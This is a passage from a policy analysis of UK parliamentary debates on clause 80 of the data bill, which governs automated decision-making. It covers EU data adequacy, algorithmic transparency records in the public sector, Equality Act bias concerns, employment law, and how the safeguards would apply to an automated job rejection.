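Clement-Jones was also worried about data adequacy, the European Commission's finding that UK law protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. This finding lets organisations in the EU send personal data to the UK without extra legal arrangements. The EU has kept the original Article 22, so clause 80 would move UK law away from EU law just as the finding came up for review.

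He wanted the government to assess the Bill's effect on adequacy before the Commission did. The crossbencher Lord Thomas, a former Lord Chief Justice, agreed, saying that people normally have a medical before they fall ill. Jones replied that the government had designed the Bill with adequacy in mind and had changed proposals that concerned the EU. She asked peers not to interfere during the review. At Report, Camrose warned that losing adequacy would be close to catastrophic for many businesses, but he thought that publishing an assessment might reveal the government's position to the EU.

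On 19 December 2025, the Commission renewed its finding until December 2031. Section 80 was already law, although most of it was not yet in force. Jones's confidence was justified to the extent that the Commission evidently did not think removing the general ban lowered British protection below the required standard.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, had been more cautious in its opinion that October. It named automated decisions as an area where British ministers could now change the rules by regulations, and wanted the Commission to watch for divergence. If ministers declared a token check meaningful, the Commission could suspend or repeal its finding before 2031.

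## Automated decisions in public services and employment

A borrower refused by one lender can try another, but a benefit claimant has no alternative to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). Several peers wanted public bodies to have extra duties when they use algorithms, and some wanted the same for employers. Jones replied that government policy already made departments open about their algorithms, and that employment law was a better way to protect workers.

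### The case for a statutory duty

On 13 December 2024, three days before Grand Committee reached clause 80, the Lords debated Lord Clement-Jones's private member's bill on public sector algorithms. Hansard's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* (2024) records the examples he gave, several of them from the campaign group Big Brother Watch. He said that councils' algorithms were secretly giving 540,000 benefit applicants a fraud risk score, and that a DWP algorithm had wrongly flagged 200,000 housing benefit claimants for possible fraud or error. In 2020 the Home Office agreed to drop a tool for sorting visa applications after campaigners challenged it over racial bias.

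His bill would have made public authorities assess the impact of an algorithmic system, and publish a record of it, before using it. They would also have had to monitor its results, train their staff and give people meaningful information about decisions it had wholly or partly made.

Clause 80's safeguards cover only decisions without meaningful human involvement. The DWP's stated strategy, which Public Law Project quotes, is to keep "humans in the loop on any decision". If its officials are meaningfully involved, a claimant whom software flags for investigation has no rights under Article 22C. Clement-Jones's bill would have covered such partly automated decisions.

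Viscount Camrose supported the bill's aims but thought it impractical to require an assessment for every update, because systems often change daily. The crossbencher Lord Tarassenko said, however, that a department relying on a commercial language model does not control the updates, and that a new version can give quite different answers to the same input. Camrose's preference for assessing only significant changes could still work, but someone would have to test each update to find out whether it was significant.

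The bill passed the Lords in February 2025. It was still in the Commons that September, according to UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*.

In Grand Committee, peers tried to add similar duties to the government's Bill. Two of their four amendments concerned the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template for public bodies to publish how and why they use algorithmic tools.

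- Amendment 119, from Viscount Colville, would have let ministers make the ATRS compulsory by regulations if departments remained slow to use it.
- Amendment 120 would have required an algorithmic impact assessment before a public authority deployed a system.
- Amendment 121 would have made the ATRS a legal requirement straight away.
- Amendment 122 would have created a public register of automated decision systems and given people a personalised explanation of decisions about them.

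Colville's main example was a DWP model that looks for fraud in applications for benefit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first universal credit payment. Hansard's *All 2 Grand Committee debates in the Lords on 16th Dec 2024* (2024) records him saying that the DWP's bias tests found disparities in whom the model was most likely to refer wrongly, for every protected characteristic examined, including age, disability and marital status. The DWP said that this raised no immediate concerns of discrimination. Colville objected that nobody outside the department could check this, because it had published so little about the model.

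### Jones's reply

Jones agreed that the public sector should be open about its algorithms but saw no need to legislate for this. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) was already mandatory for government departments and arm's-length bodies (public bodies with some independence from ministers). Before receiving funds for a relevant tool, a team had to commit to publishing a record.

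She gave two further reasons in the debate on the private member's bill. The government had chosen a policy over legislation "in the first instance" so that it could test and improve the standard. She also thought the template served much of the same purpose as an impact assessment, because it asks about risks and about alternatives to the tool.

Colville had drafted Amendment 119 so that ministers could change the standard as they learned more, and they would not have had to use the power at all. The wish to keep the standard flexible is therefore reasonable but not an argument against the amendment. Colville also reminded Jones that in opposition she had proposed a compulsory ATRS herself, in almost the same terms.

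Her policy also had a large gap, because the ATRS was mandatory for central government but only recommended for the rest of the public sector. It therefore did not bind the councils that were scoring benefit applicants. The private member's bill would have applied to public authorities generally.

Public Law Project found further gaps in the link to spending. Jones had not said what would happen if a team took the money and never published a record, or explained how the government would deal with projects too cheap to need central approval and tools already in use. One such tool, the DWP's model for benefit advances, still had no ATRS record in early 2025. Departments could also ask for exemptions, and the government had not disclosed what these were. As Colville accepted, some secrecy is justified because a fraudster could learn from a detailed account of how a department detects fraud.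 But unless the government publishes at least the grounds for an exemption, the public cannot judge whether it is justified.

### Baroness Freeman and the December records

Jones told the Committee on 16 December that she hoped to publish more records "imminently" and that they would reassure peers. The government published 14 records the next day, as Jones (2025) confirmed in a letter to Camrose, *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*.

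The crossbencher Baroness Freeman read the records and was not reassured. She had been responsible for online tools that help doctors and patients decide on cancer treatment, and medical device rules had required her to provide evidence that they worked. At Report stage she gave peers two examples, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, of records with no such evidence.

The first concerned Find Exporters, an algorithm at the Department for Business and Trade. Under "model performance", the record named the statistical methods the department had used to test the algorithm but gave no results. It referred readers to a web page the public could not open.

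The other record described a trial in Cambridgeshire of an object detection system from an outside supplier. The only performance figure it gave was the supplier's own, an average precision of 43.5% in a "testing environment". Average precision combines how many of a system's detections are correct with how many of the real objects it finds, so this figure does not mean that the system was wrong more often than right. The same score might be respectable on a hard test and poor on an easy one, so a resident could not tell from it how well the system would work on a Cambridgeshire street.

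Freeman's Amendment 35 would have dealt with this by adding to Clement-Jones's Amendment 34, which required public authorities to publish details of their systems. Amendment 35 would have made them also publish how well each system performed in realistic use, and keep the results up to date. Freeman wanted people to know, for example, whether a system agreed with a human assessor 95% or 60% of the time, and whether it did worse for some groups.

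Lord Vallance, replying for the government, accepted that the records were "not yet in the state in which we would wish them to be". He said a new digital centre of government would offer departments a service to test their systems before release. When Freeman asked whether departments would have to publish the results, Vallance said he expected the government to publish as much as it could, but made no commitment. Clement-Jones did not move Amendment 34, so peers did not vote on either proposal.

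Freeman's criticism damages Jones's case more than the small number of records does. A department can fill in the template, satisfy the policy and still leave out what the public would most want to know. Making the ATRS compulsory, as Amendment 121 proposed, would not have solved this unless departments also had to report results in the template.

### How many records exist now

Compliance was poor at first. In March 2024, only eight of 32 organisations told the National Audit Office that they always or usually complied with the standard, and only seven records existed, according to Computer Weekly. The largest departments' first records were due by July 2024, but Colville could find only eight records in total that December.

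By March 2025 there were 33 Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) records, and the Commons Public Accounts Committee warned that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk. In HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), the government said it would aim to publish a record by the end of the year for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March. The target excluded arm's-length bodies. The government also said that officials who approve digital spending above certain thresholds now checked AI projects for compliance with the ATRS.

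The number of records then rose quickly. In November 2025 a minister put it at "over 36" in *Public Sector* (Murray, 2025). Four months later there were 125, so either most of the records appeared around the deadline or his figure was out of date. The government met its target, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website.

MPs were not satisfied with the new total, which appears in the Public Accounts Committee's *Government use of data analytics on error and fraud* (2026). Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* reported the committee's complaint that there were "still only 125" records. The science department had admitted to the committee that some expected records were missing. Only 11 of the 125 mentioned fraud, although several of the cases that had worried peers involved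 fraud detection. This is consistent with the claim that the government met its target, which covered only tools that departments had already identified by March 2025.

The share of tools that the 125 records represent is unknown. Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, told Parliament that no single reporting system counts every AI tool that central government uses. He confirmed that the ATRS was still a policy, not a legal requirement, and that the government still enforced it through spending controls.

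Critics often point to Canada, which also relies on an internal government policy. Public Law Project reported that Canadian federal bodies had published 25 algorithmic impact assessments by February 2025, while an independent register listed 303 automated tools. The two figures may not count quite the same things, but the difference is still large enough to matter. Clement-Jones had based his own bill on the Canadian policy and called it perfectly practical. Baroness Lane-Fox, who chairs the panel advising on the government's digital centre, had heard that implementing it was slow and required much staff time and training.

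The number of British records nearly quadrupled in a year without a statute, which gives Jones's position some support. But the rise came after a parliamentary committee had complained and the government had set itself a public deadline. A legal duty would not depend on MPs' continued interest, and it could have covered the councils and police forces that the policy leaves out.

### Bias and the Equality Act

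Jones answered Amendment 112, a proposed ban on automated decisions that breach the Equality Act 2010, by saying that controllers must already obey that Act. She added that complying with data protection principles such as fairness and accuracy would ensure that organisations dealt with the risk of bias.

The amendment would mostly have repeated an existing ban, but she was too confident in her claim about the principles. An organisation can intend to be fair and still not know that its system treats one group worse than another. The DWP knew about the disparities in its model only because it had looked for them.

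In its impact assessment for the Bill, the government accepted that more automation could lead to more discrimination. It relied on the stricter rules for special category data to reduce the risk. Public Law Project replied that those rules would not reduce it, because an algorithm can discriminate without using such data. The formula that lowered the A-level grades of many disadvantaged students in 2020 used no special category data. In the Netherlands, a system called SyRI drew on records such as water bills, and Public Law Project says the system led officials to accuse innocent migrants of welfare fraud.

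Age and marital status, like sex, are protected characteristics under the Equality Act but not special category data. If a model rejected someone partly because of her age, she would therefore have to rely on the safeguards and on discrimination law, and would need some evidence of bias to bring a claim. Amendments 34, 35 and 120 would have helped her more than Amendment 112, because they would have made public bodies test their systems and publish the results, which could have provided that evidence.

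### Amendment 123C and employment law

Lord Knight, a Labour peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on the future of work, asked why the private member's bill covered only public authorities. He said companies were using automated systems to hire, manage and fire people, and that warehouse and delivery workers on zero-hours contracts were working flat out under such systems to deliver Christmas presents.

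Amendment 123C to the government's Bill was Clement-Jones's attempt to deal with the workplace. Its text, published by UK Parliament, was milder than the debate suggested. Within 12 months, the Secretary of State would have had to produce a report on how automated decisions and AI affect workers. The report would have recommended how employers should take account of three aims:

- workers and their representatives should know when, how and why an employer uses such systems;
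- they should have some control over the data that an employer collects about them;
- they should be able to use that data to organise and improve their conditions.

The amendment would not have given workers any new rights. Clement-Jones justified it with research from the Institute for the Future of Work, which had found that harm to workers often falls into a gap between data protection law and employment law. Data protection law deals with information about individuals. If software speeds up the work of a whole warehouse, it damages everyone's working conditions, and the data about any one worker may not explain the harm.

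Knight supported the amendment but wanted much more. He called for employers to assess how their algorithms affected pay, health, contracts, training and equal opportunities. The assessments would continue for as long as the system was in use and involve workers' representatives. He pointed out that even techUK, the industry body that backed clause 80, regarded employment decisions as higher risk and needing special attention.

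Jones, a former UNISON official, was sympathetic, but she said that employment law was better suited to regulating technology at work than data protection law "in isolation". She promised that the government would "return to these issues" through its plan to make work pay and its Employment Rights Bill, but did not name a measure or give a date.

Baroness Jones's argument works well for the warehouse case, because employment law can deal with hours, pay and consultation whatever data an employer holds. The argument is less convincing as a reason to reject Amendment 123C, which would only have required a report. Ministers could have used the report's findings to decide what the employment legislation should contain.

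The Employment Rights Act 2025 became law that December, after Jones had left office. Its main reforms concern insecure work, dismissal and trade unions, and some will help workers managed by software. Workers on zero-hours contracts will gain rights to guaranteed hours, reasonable notice of shifts and payment for shifts cancelled at short notice, whether a manager or an algorithm draws up the rota. From January 2027 employees will be able to claim unfair dismissal after six months instead of two years. An employer that dismisses someone solely on the basis of software output would find it hard to show that it acted reasonably.

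These reforms do not achieve the first aim of Amendment 123C, which was to require an employer to tell its staff that it uses an algorithm to manage them. They also do not help unsuccessful job applicants.

### A rejected job application

Lord Lucas was concerned about his daughter's friends, who were applying for their first jobs and receiving hundreds of rejections without explanation. He told Jones that he had studied clause 80 for the safeguards she described and had "failed" to find them. He asked her to take him through the clause using the example of a job application, and she agreed to write to him.

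If software scores and rejects a graduate's application for a trainee post and no employee reads it, the safeguards apply. The decision is solely automated, and it is significant because the graduate loses the chance of a job.

Many cases will be less clear. An employer might receive 2,000 applications and use software to choose 50 for a recruiter to read. The recruiter takes a real part in choosing among the 50, but nobody has considered the other 1,950. The employer could argue that it made one hiring decision and that a person was properly involved in it. A rejected graduate could reply that the software had decided her case before the recruiter started. The court's reasoning in the *SCHUFA* case on credit scores supports her argument.

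Like the lender, the employer no longer needs one of the old exceptions. Consent was an awkward exception for employers to use, because an applicant who wants the job is hardly free to refuse. The stricter rules for sensitive data still apply if the software considers a disability she mentioned on the form, but not if it lowers her score because of the year she left school, even though that reveals her age.

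The graduate must then receive information about the decision. Jones's letter to Camrose set out what the law already required in January 2025, including "meaningful information about the logic involved". For a job application, that might be a statement that the software scores qualifications and experience. Such a statement would not tell her that the software had failed to recognise her degree. Lucas wanted young people to learn from their rejections, but Article 22C does not guarantee them a reason, so they would have to rely on the ICO's guidance for that.

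A job applicant who suspects a mistake in an automated decision can explain it, ask for a human to review her application and contest the result. But Article 22C sets no deadline and does not make the employer keep the post open, so the reviewer might agree with her after someone else has started work. Vallance told peers that ministers could use regulations to impose a time limit if employers and others proved slow to respond. Even with a time limit, an applicant with hundreds of rejections would have to challenge each one separately.

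She would also be unlikely to discover discrimination in this way. In November 2024, a month before Lucas spoke, the ICO published its audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools. Some of the tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed a candidate's gender or ethnicity from details such as their name, and the ICO did not think these guesses were accurate enough even for monitoring bias. The companies accepted all of the ICO's almost 300 recommendations in full or in part.

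An applicant removed by such a filter would have seen only a rejection email. The ICO found the filters because it inspected the tools. In June 2025 it made recruitment a priority in its AI and biometrics strategy, promising to examine how large employers and recruitment platforms use automated decisions.
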